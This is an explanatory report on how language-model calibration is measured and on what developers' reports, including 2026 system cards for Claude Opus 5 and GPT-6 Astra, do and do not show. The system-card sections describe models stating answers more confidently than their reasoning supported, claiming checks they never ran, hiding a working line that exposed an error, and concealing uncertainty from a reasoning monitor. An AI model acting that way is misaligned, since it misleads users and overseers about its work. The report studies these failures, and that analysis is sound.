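# Calibration of commercial language models: what has been published and what outsiders have not tested

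## What calibration is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that produces text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large ones, and people (and, increasingly, other programs) act on their answers. Wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones, so a confidence score could help. This is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%, that estimates the chance that an answer is right. A model is calibrated if these numbers match the results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of right answers, and underconfident if it is lower.

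Research on calibration predates language models. Glenn Brier published a score for probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950, and statisticians have worked on the problem since. Later work on neural networks often cites *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared two image classifiers on the same pictures. The older five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The modern 110-layer network classified more pictures correctly, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. This matters for uses like medical diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network has low confidence. That only works if low confidence goes with a higher chance of error.

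### A property of many answers

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level at once:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Calibration can't be judged from a single answer. If a model gives an answer with 80% confidence and the answer is wrong, the model may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Testers therefore need many answers with about the same confidence. Because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, a finite test will rarely contain enough answers at exactly 0.80, so testers sort the answers into bins (0.8 to 0.9, say) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right.

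The result also depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose a model gives every answer 70% confidence, and gets 90% of history questions right but only 50% of chemistry questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated, but on the chemistry questions alone it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is a property of a confidence score and a set of questions together, and that any split of the questions by topic or difficulty can reveal subsets where the score is far off. A model that is well calibrated on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) may therefore be poorly calibrated on the questions that a particular hospital or law firm asks.

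Calibration and accuracy are separate measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, a user can catch those errors. If the other's confidence stays flat, the user can't use it to tell errors from correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases that would not occur in practice but show why a calibration figure can't replace an accuracy figure. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

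Discrimination is a different property, namely how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the confidence values are. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because its answers at 60% are always right and its answers at 50% are always wrong. But its discrimination is perfect, because every wrong answer falls below a threshold of 55% and every right answer falls above it.

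### Four signals that can serve as confidence

Anyone measuring calibration has to choose how to get the model's confidence, and there are four main options.

One measure of a model's confidence in an answer is token probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For an answer with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71.

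Token probabilities are easiest to interpret as confidence on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters this way and found the largest ones well calibrated. Calibration depended heavily on the format. Without visible options, "Washington" competes for probability with "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability may only reflect how many ways there are to phrase the same answer. For open questions, they used a workaround they call P(True). The model proposes an answer and is then asked, in a follow-up prompt, whether that answer is true or false. The probability of the token for "true" is used as the confidence.

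A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a probability. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 challenges in theoretical computer science, the model reports the probability that an outside verifier will accept its proof. This method works on any model that takes and produces text. But the stated probability is generated text, and it may not match the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

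To get answer agreement, a tester runs the same question several times with random sampling switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share that match:

$$\text{answer agreement} = \frac{\text{number of samples that give the same answer}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

If 12 of 16 samples give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 0.75. The method assumes, as Matta and colleagues spell out, that the spread of the samples reflects how uncertain the model is about the answer. But a model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and drew three extra samples for each. The extra samples unanimously supported four of the nine wrong answers from one model and two of the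 eight from the other. These counts show that the problem exists but are too small to estimate how common it is.

These signals also differ in the number of model calls and the access they require. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence takes one call and no special access, answer agreement takes one call per sample, and token probability takes one call but requires an interface that returns the probabilities. Many commercial interfaces do not return them.

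Finally, a model's behaviour can signal how confident it is. It may hedge, softening a claim with words like "possibly", or abstain, giving no answer. Ordinary users see these signals without asking for them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models hedged rarely and inconsistently. Hedges are also hard to score because somebody first has to turn the words into numbers, and people disagree on the numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a survey in which some respondents read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to fifty percent. Abstention is an even cruder signal, since a model either answers or does not, and how to score it is a separate problem.

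A model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another because they measure different things. Token probability measures how likely a particular string of text is, given the text before it. Agreement measures how stable the answer is under resampling. Stated confidence depends on how the model learned to write about certainty, from its training text and from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That later training can also shift the token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated on token probability at first, but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after an adjustment to the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities together. Such an adjustment doesn't change the confidence stated in a finished answer.

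The gaps between signals can be very large. Matta and colleagues took one open model, a 30-billion-parameter member of the Qwen family, and compared three signals on 1,500 short factual questions. The typical distance between confidence and accuracy was 0.78 for stated confidence, 0.70 for a version of P(True), and 0.25 for agreement among 16 samples. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) scored stated confidence and token probability on the same answers from five models, and on average stated confidence came out 25 to 60 points higher. (One of the five, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, had an accuracy of 16%.)

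Stated confidence and behaviour can also contradict each other. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and separately let them answer or pass. A right answer scored one point, a wrong one minus two and a pass zero, so answering had the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Of 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet the models passed on about 27% of those questions, which they would have answered if they had acted on their stated confidence.

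Researchers have not agreed on which confidence signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) lists earlier studies that favour stated confidence, token probability and answer agreement respectively, and shows that the best signal can change depending on what text precedes the answer when the token probability is measured. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

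### Five measures and one hundred answers

Calibration can be calculated from the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. If it gets 40 of the first group and 30 of the second right, its accuracy is 70% and its average confidence is 75%.

Such results are usually plotted in a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each bin is a point or a bar, and perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the point at (0.9, 0.8) is a little below the diagonal and the point at (0.6, 0.6) is on it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. A bar far from the diagonal may represent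 only three answers, so they print a histogram of the confidences alongside.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Write $N$ for the number of answers, $n_b$ for the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ for the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

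In the example, the gap is 0.10 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower one, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The tester chooses how to divide the answers into bins, and this choice can change the result. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error uses the same bins but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

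$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

In the example, the RMS error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.07. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and the two are equal only when every bin is off by the same amount. The appendix to *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) gives both versions and notes the inequality. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports the RMS version, as do benchmarks that copy its method, so a reader should check which version a table uses before comparing it with another.

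Neither number shows the direction of the error. For that there is the signed gap, which is just mean confidence minus accuracy. Let $p_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)$$

Here the signed gap is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, and the positive sign means overconfidence. The direction matters because average ECE can stay almost the same while underconfidence turns into overconfidence. Kim and Kang read token probabilities in two different contexts, for the same answers from five open models on four datasets. The average ECE was 0.309 in one context and 0.308 in the other, but mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset in the first context and above it in all 20 in the second. However, in the signed gap, overconfidence on some answers cancels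 underconfidence on others.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the example, the 40 right answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the 10 wrong ones 0.81 each. The 30 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.205. The 10 wrong answers at 90% account for nearly two fifths of the score.

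The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. If a group of answers is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 for each gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so scores from different question sets are not comparable without a baseline, such as the expected score from guessing. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This is better than the example model's 0.205, even though that model got 70 answers out of 100 right.

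AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The name comes from a plot, but there is an easier way to think about it. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

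Sorting at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The example has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 of them (40 right answers at 90%, times 20 wrong ones at 60%). The two confidences are equal in 1,000 pairs, which count as half, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 300. AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62, a little better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if the model had written 80% wherever it wrote 90%, the ECE would fall to zero and AUROC would stay at 0.62.

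### Zero calibration error, no sorting

Suppose a model reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal and the ECE, RMS error and signed gap are all zero. But the confidence scores don't help a user find the 30 answers in a hundred that are wrong. Right and wrong answers all have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

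The table compares this model with the worked example and with the earlier model that assigns 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. All three have 70 right answers out of 100.

| Measure | 90% or 60% (worked example) | Always 70% | 60% if right, 50% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0.43 |
| RMS error | 0.07 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Signed gap | +0.05 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.187 |
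| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The constant model has the best ECE of the three, but the worst AUROC and, narrowly, the worst Brier score. The model with perfect sorting has a very poor ECE but the lowest Brier score. Its confidence levels would also be easy to correct, since anyone who had seen a few hundred graded answers could replace 60% with 100% and 50% with 0%. The constant model can't be corrected this way because it gives every answer the same confidence.

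The Brier score lands where it does because it combines both properties. *AugMix* (2019) splits it into the square of the RMS error and a second term called refinement. Refinement is the average over the bins of accuracy times one minus accuracy, and it is small when each bin is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the worked example the two parts are 0.005 and 0.200. For the constant model they are 0 and 0.210. (The split is exact when all the answers in a bin share one confidence, as they do here.)

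Meteorologists use a finer split with three parts. Reliability is the squared calibration error again. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and with 70% right it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the separate bins spreads out around the overall accuracy, and it counts in the model's favour:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

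The example gives 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The constant model has a resolution of zero, because it has only one bin.

Some real models behave much like the constant model. Ghosh and colleagues applied this three-part split to 842 questions for which they had both stated confidence and answer agreement from the same small Qwen models of at most 7 billion parameters. The models got about 28% of these questions right. Stated confidence had a better ECE than answer agreement (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence never went above 50% once adjusted for calibration. Answer agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A tester who looked only at ECE would have picked stated confidence, even though it was worse at showing which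 answers to check.

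## What developers report about their own models

A developer can test calibration more thoroughly than anyone else because it can read every token probability, run the model as it was before the last stages of training, and search the training transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI both published calibration tests between 2022 and 2024. Their system cards for two 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, contain long sections on honesty and factual errors, but the tests in those sections don't measure calibration.

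### Early tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best-known favourable result from a developer is still the 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic that large models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. But in the same paper, calibration got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. These estimates were good on the kind of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, but were less well calibrated there. Anthropic did not yet sell a model, so all these results concern research models.

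OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", from March 2023, compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI measured the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A to D on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007, which is nearly perfect, to 0.074 after post-training. The model's ability hardly changed, with an average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams of 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

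The figure of 0.074 may understate the problem for someone who sees only the chosen answer, because OpenAI's plot bins the model's confidence in all four options, including the three it did not choose. Suppose a model puts 95% on its chosen option and is right 80% of the time. The gap for that option is 15 points. The other three options share the remaining 5% of the confidence, but one of them is correct 20% of the time, so their gaps average 5 points. The average gap across all four options is then 7.5 points, half the gap for the chosen answer.

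In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and published calibration plots for four of its own commercial models. It asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. It also measured answer agreement by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the model's most common answer came up. Accuracy rose with both measures, but stated confidence was well above accuracy for every model, especially the smaller ones. Answer agreement was better calibrated, and for o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, it roughly equaled accuracy.

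The overconfidence in those plots comes partly from how the questions were chosen. OpenAI's question writers looked for facts that its existing models got wrong at least some of the time. A model that is well calibrated on everyday questions will tend to look overconfident on such a set, because the selection removes many of the questions it would answer both confidently and correctly.

These three tests should not be read as a trend because they used different models and questions. The 2022 and 2023 results are also based mainly on token probability, while the 2024 results are based on what a model writes. Only the GPT-4 comparison isolates a cause, because it changes only the training and keeps the questions and the signal the same.

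### A review of nine model families

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the public reports and model cards of nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine documents give results on dozens of benchmarks, but according to the review, none includes calibration results. They note that the earlier GPT-4 report did include them, but later releases did not continue the practice.

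In a footnote, they describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. A single calibration plot in an appendix would refute the word "none". They do not describe how they searched or what they would have counted as a calibration result. The lack of a criterion is awkward because their list of confidence signals includes refusing to answer, and some developers publish how often a model declines a question.

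The choice of models also limits what the review can show about commercial products. Six of the nine are open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, so outside researchers can measure calibration themselves when a developer hasn't reported it. Only GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are closed. The review covers Meta only through Llama 3, whose report dates from 2024, and does not cover xAI.

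Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers leave calibration out by convention. Training improves what developers measure, they say, and developers do not generally measure calibration. They expect this neglect to do harm because post-training can make a model's confidence diverge from its accuracy in several ways. In their own earlier work, for example, assistant models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the same answer came from the user. Another example is sycophancy, where a model shifts its confidence towards whatever the user already believes. If they are right, a good calibration result for a raw model may not hold for the assistant that a company sells.

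The two closed models with the most detailed recent documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic were released too late for the review to include, so their cards can be used as a new test of the review's claim.

### Five honesty tests for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, has a section on honesty and hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact). The section contains five tests, including one called "Overconfidence". None of the five compares confidence scores with accuracy.

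The test that comes closest uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics for which the company Artificial Analysis also publishes its own measurements. Anthropic ran the public part itself, without web search, and gave each correct answer one point, each incorrect answer minus one and each abstention zero. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.49 points per question, between its predecessor Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's more capable Mythos models.

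A net score on its own says little about how often an attempted answer is right. Write $c$, $w$ and $a$ for the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

$$c - w = 0.49, \qquad c + w + a = 1$$

A model would get this net score of 49% if it answered 49% of the questions, all correctly, and abstained on the rest, or if it never abstained and was right 74.5% of the time. Anthropic therefore also plots the shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately, and comparing these with Opus 4.8's is more informative than the net score. Opus 5's accuracy is 11% higher and its hallucination rate is 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 abstains on about 17 fewer questions in every hundred.

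Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Anthropic's scoring gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, so the change adds five points per hundred questions. For a user who loses more than about 1.8 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one (11 divided by 6), Opus 4.8 would have been the better choice. A calibrated confidence score would let each user set a cut-off that suits their own needs, whereas an abstention rate reflects the single cut-off that the developer's training happened to produce.

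In the "Overconfidence" test, the model works with a command-line tool that it never saw in training. A simulated teammate gives it a command that would not have worked and asks for something similar. The model should look up the syntax in the documentation before it runs a command that could change the system, and it scores poorly if it guesses. Scores run from 1 to 5. Opus 5 scores higher than every earlier Claude model and close to the maximum, so the test has little room to show further progress.

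This is reasonable to test because a careless command can do real damage. But the score depends on whether the model checked, and the model never states a confidence. A model could look up every command and still write "95% sure" next to factual answers that are right half the time, so users can't judge from Opus 5's near-perfect score whether to believe the percentages it writes.

MASK, another public benchmark in the section, compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it has stated. On 904 prompts, Opus 5 contradicted its own belief slightly more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, and less often than the other models in the comparison. MASK measures consistency with the model's belief rather than with the facts, so a model that is certain of something false and sticks to it counts as honest, although it would score poorly on a calibration test.

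In the remaining two tests, the model has to notice problems in technical work. Opus 5 flagged the problem every time in data analyses where Anthropic had planted a flaw in the data or the code. It also got every case right in simulations where hasty investigation would lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. The correct decision in that last test is always to leave the machine alone, so a model that never acted would get a perfect score, much as a model that gives every answer the same confidence can reach a perfect ECE. Anthropic points out that Opus 4.7 scores higher than Mythos 5 on this test because it is more hesitant, without being more thorough.

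### Confident answers that the reasoning did not support

In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic bases this on a review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results.

The review covered about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase of training, across thousands of task environments. Opus 4.8 summarized the transcripts, then summarized the summaries, and picked out common or odd patterns. Various Claude models read around 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly. In the clearest worrying pattern, the model gave a final answer with more confidence than the reasoning it had written before answering could support. Most of these cases involved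 mathematics.

Anthropic gives the example of a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning text, the model writes that the answer to this sort of puzzle is often B and that it cannot see the pattern clearly, then chooses B. In its answer to the user, it describes checking the diagonals on the faces, which it never did, and gives B without qualification.

This review compared the model's answers with its own reasoning text. It shows that the answers sounded surer than the reasoning, but not whether they were right. The card also gives no rate, and "a surprising number" out of 1.5 million could be hundreds or tens of thousands. To measure calibration, Anthropic would have to collect the cases where the model wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing, and count how many of those guesses were correct. It may well have the data, because reinforcement learning depends on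 scoring the attempts.

More rarely, the model's final answer differed from the one it had settled on in its reasoning, usually by a small amount. In one case, the model was asked to rate how likely a body of code was to compile. Its reasoning repeatedly arrived at 0.85, but it then answered 0.82 without explanation. A difference of 0.03 would hardly matter to a user, but it shows that a model's stated probability can differ from the one it reached in its reasoning.

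Before the new model's release, testers inside Anthropic also complained of overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data and often followed by theatrical retractions. External testers broadly agreed. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft understated what Anthropic had measured on pilot traffic, where confident claims that the new model later withdrew seemed to be elevated. Anthropic says it then revised the draft, but its account of pilot use contains no figures. So Anthropic had at least one internal measurement of overconfident behaviour in July 2026 that the public can't see. The company says it plans to develop new metrics for overconfidence.

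Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions to examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, largely from an early version of Opus 5. When the model invented facts, the descriptions often indicated that it represented them as fabricated. If that reading is correct, the model makes some false statements without expressing doubt, even though it has the information needed to lower its confidence. But the finding can't show how common this is, because the transcripts had already been flagged and the descriptions are themselves generated by a model.

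In monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic, fewer than 0.01% of completions seriously misled the user about how the model had reached its answer. In one, the model calculated a sum of 3,300, found that this was not among the multiple-choice options, picked 3,600, and left out the line of working that would have exposed the mismatch. The low rate is reassuring about deliberate misdirection of that severity, but it has little bearing on calibration, since a model can be badly overconfident even when it describes every step of its work accurately.

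### Errors and concealed uncertainty in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on September 3, 2026, has ten main sections on subjects from teenage users to cyberattacks. None of the evaluations in those sections compares the model's confidence in its answers with how often those answers are right.

OpenAI's short section on hallucinations describes a test built from conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removed identifying details, had the new model, Astra, respond, and measured how often its responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings where the model reasons very little.

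OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because the selection favours cases where models go wrong. The selection may also make a new model look unfairly better than an old one. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the second will look better on a set made up of the first model's mistakes. How far this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which earlier models produced the flagged answers. Both measures concern only accuracy, so a response with an error counts the same whether the model hedged the claim or presented it as certain.

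The section on alignment, which covers whether the model acts as its users and developers intend, does address confidence. OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using a language model to simulate any tool responses. An automated monitor then checked the transcripts, including the reasoning text, for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Low-severity misbehaviour includes overstating confidence and claiming more success than the work justified. The monitor flagged misbehaviour at severity 1 or 2 in 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra, and "concealed uncertainty" is among the categories that decreased.

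That looks like progress on the same fault Anthropic found in Opus 5's training transcripts, but the monitor relies on the reasoning text to find concealed uncertainty. OpenAI reports in another section that Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative than its predecessor's, and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra conceals uncertainty less often, or that it writes less of it down. OpenAI's published figures don't separate the two explanations. A calibration test would avoid this problem because it needs only the stated confidence and the correct answer.

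Two smaller tests check whether the model is truthful about its own work. In coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports, such as claiming actions it had not completed or checks it had not run, four times as often as Astra. In tasks that called for a web search when the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Neither test measures calibration, because both concern facts available to the model rather than questions where it can't be sure.

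The card contains one test in which the model's probabilities are scored against what happened, and it appears in the assessment of biological risk. The data come from an unpublished laboratory experiment in which viruses that infect bacteria evolved for 30 days alongside small rings of DNA called plasmids. At each checkpoint, the model sees the mutations so far and must assign a score to every mutation that could come next. The scores serve as a probability forecast, and the metric is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast gave more probability to the mutations that then appeared:

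$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln q_m$$

Here $M$ is the number of mutations that appeared and $q_m$ is the probability the model gave to mutation $m$. This is the usual averaged form, but OpenAI does not spell out its formula. Astra scored 13.13, and a version without safety refusals scored 12.58. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 9.40. If OpenAI used this formula, 13.13 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 500,000 for a mutation that appeared, and 9.40 to about one in 12,000.

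Like the Brier score, the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule that reflects both calibration and knowledge. A forecaster can score poorly by being overconfident or by not knowing which mutations are likely. OpenAI uses the test to find out whether the model has too much knowledge of viral evolution, so it has no reason to separate the two. The model could also use Python and specialized biology models to build its forecast, so the result measures its modelling skill more than its confidence in its own answers.

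The card gives the model's confidence no stated role in deciding when an agent can act alone. OpenAI gives the deployed agent a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before certain purchases or messages. In simulated office work designed to cause accidents, this policy reduced the rate of unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy sorts actions by type, so the model's confidence in a purchase doesn't affect whether it needs approval. This is a sensible design as long as nobody has shown that the model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

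### What a calibration figure would require

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers could report calibration immediately, because most benchmarks already provide the data needed to compute the standard metrics. Anthropic, for example, already has a grade for every AA-Omniscience answer. It could also get a confidence score by adding a line to the prompt that asks for a percentage, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA in 2024.

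The argument is sound for questions with short, checkable answers, but the work is harder than the two researchers make it sound. Benchmarks rarely come with confidence scores, and the researchers concede that stated confidence is sensitive to the prompt's wording and that benchmarks have no standard format for it. They also leave long, open-ended answers as an unsolved problem, since it is unclear what counts as "the answer" or as "right". Many requests to commercial models call for answers of this kind.

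Returning to the GPT-4 report's method would be harder. That method uses the probability the model assigns to the answer letter, which works for a model that answers immediately. Astra normally writes out its reasoning first, and the reasoning has usually settled on a letter before Astra gives its answer, so the probability of that letter will tend to be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was good. OpenAI tested Astra with reasoning switched off, for a different purpose, and has no current plans to offer that setting to customers.

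A published calibration figure would still come from the developer's own evaluation and could contain errors. On September 22, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health benchmark because the original tests had been misconfigured. The company found and disclosed the mistake itself, though outsiders could in principle have found it too because the benchmark is public. Outsiders can check few of the tests closest to calibration in the two cards, because most depend on private conversations, training transcripts or unpublished data.

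Readers can't safely apply a calibration figure for one version of a model to another, because post-training changed GPT-4's calibration error by a factor of ten. Anthropic states that its results come from the final version of Opus 5 unless it specifies otherwise, but the training review and the study of internal activity drew on earlier stages. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

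The table lists the main tests. The last column covers the method and the questions, on the assumption that the model is still on sale.

| Document and model version | Signal | Question set | Metric | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, 2022: Anthropic research models of up to 52 billion parameters | Token probability and trained estimates of knowing the answer | Mostly public question sets | Calibration plots and ECE | Not on the same models, which Anthropic did not release |
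| GPT-4 report, 2023: GPT-4 before and after post-training | Token probability | Subset of MMLU | ECE: 0.007 before, 0.074 after | No: it needs the raw model |
| SimpleQA, 2024: four OpenAI models, including o1-preview | Stated confidence and answer agreement | 4,326 public factual questions | Calibration plots | Yes |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, factual questions | Abstention | Public part of AA-Omniscience | Correct minus incorrect: 0.49 | Yes |
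| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, "Overconfidence" | None; checks whether the model reads the documentation | Simulated command-line tasks | Score from 1 to 5 | No: the card describes the tasks without supplying them |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 in the final phase of training | Reasoning text against final answer | About 1.5 million training attempts | No rate given | No: it needs training transcripts |
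| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, hallucinations | None | ChatGPT conversations flagged by users | Share of responses with an error | No: the conversations are private |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | Reasoning text and actions, read by a monitor | 54,218 internal tasks | Share of tasks flagged | No: it needs internal tasks and reasoning text |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, with and without safety refusals, viral evolution | Probabilities for possible mutations | Unpublished laboratory data | Negative log-likelihood: 13.13 and 12.58 | No: the data are unpublished |

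## What outsiders can reach on a closed model

A closed model runs on its developer's servers. Outsiders send it text through an application programming interface (API) and see only what the developer chooses to return. They can still test the model's calibration, though their choice of method depends on which confidence signals the API returns. How far to trust the result depends on who controlled each stage of the test.

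### Who controls the test

An evaluation is independent if people outside the developer design it, run it, grade it and decide whether to publish the results. Control over any one of these stages can be enough to change a calibration figure.

A calibration figure depends on who chooses the questions, the model version, the grader and the results to publish. A model that looks calibrated on easy questions can look badly overconfident on hard ones. The figure applies only to the version tested, and companies often sell a model under a name that always points to the latest version, so a test from March may describe a model that customers can no longer buy in June. Testing under a dated version name avoids this problem for as long as the company keeps that version running. Many answers are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, and a lenient grader makes an overconfident model look better.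 A developer that measures calibration on ten sets of questions and publishes only the best three results will give readers too favorable an impression of the model, even if those results are accurate.

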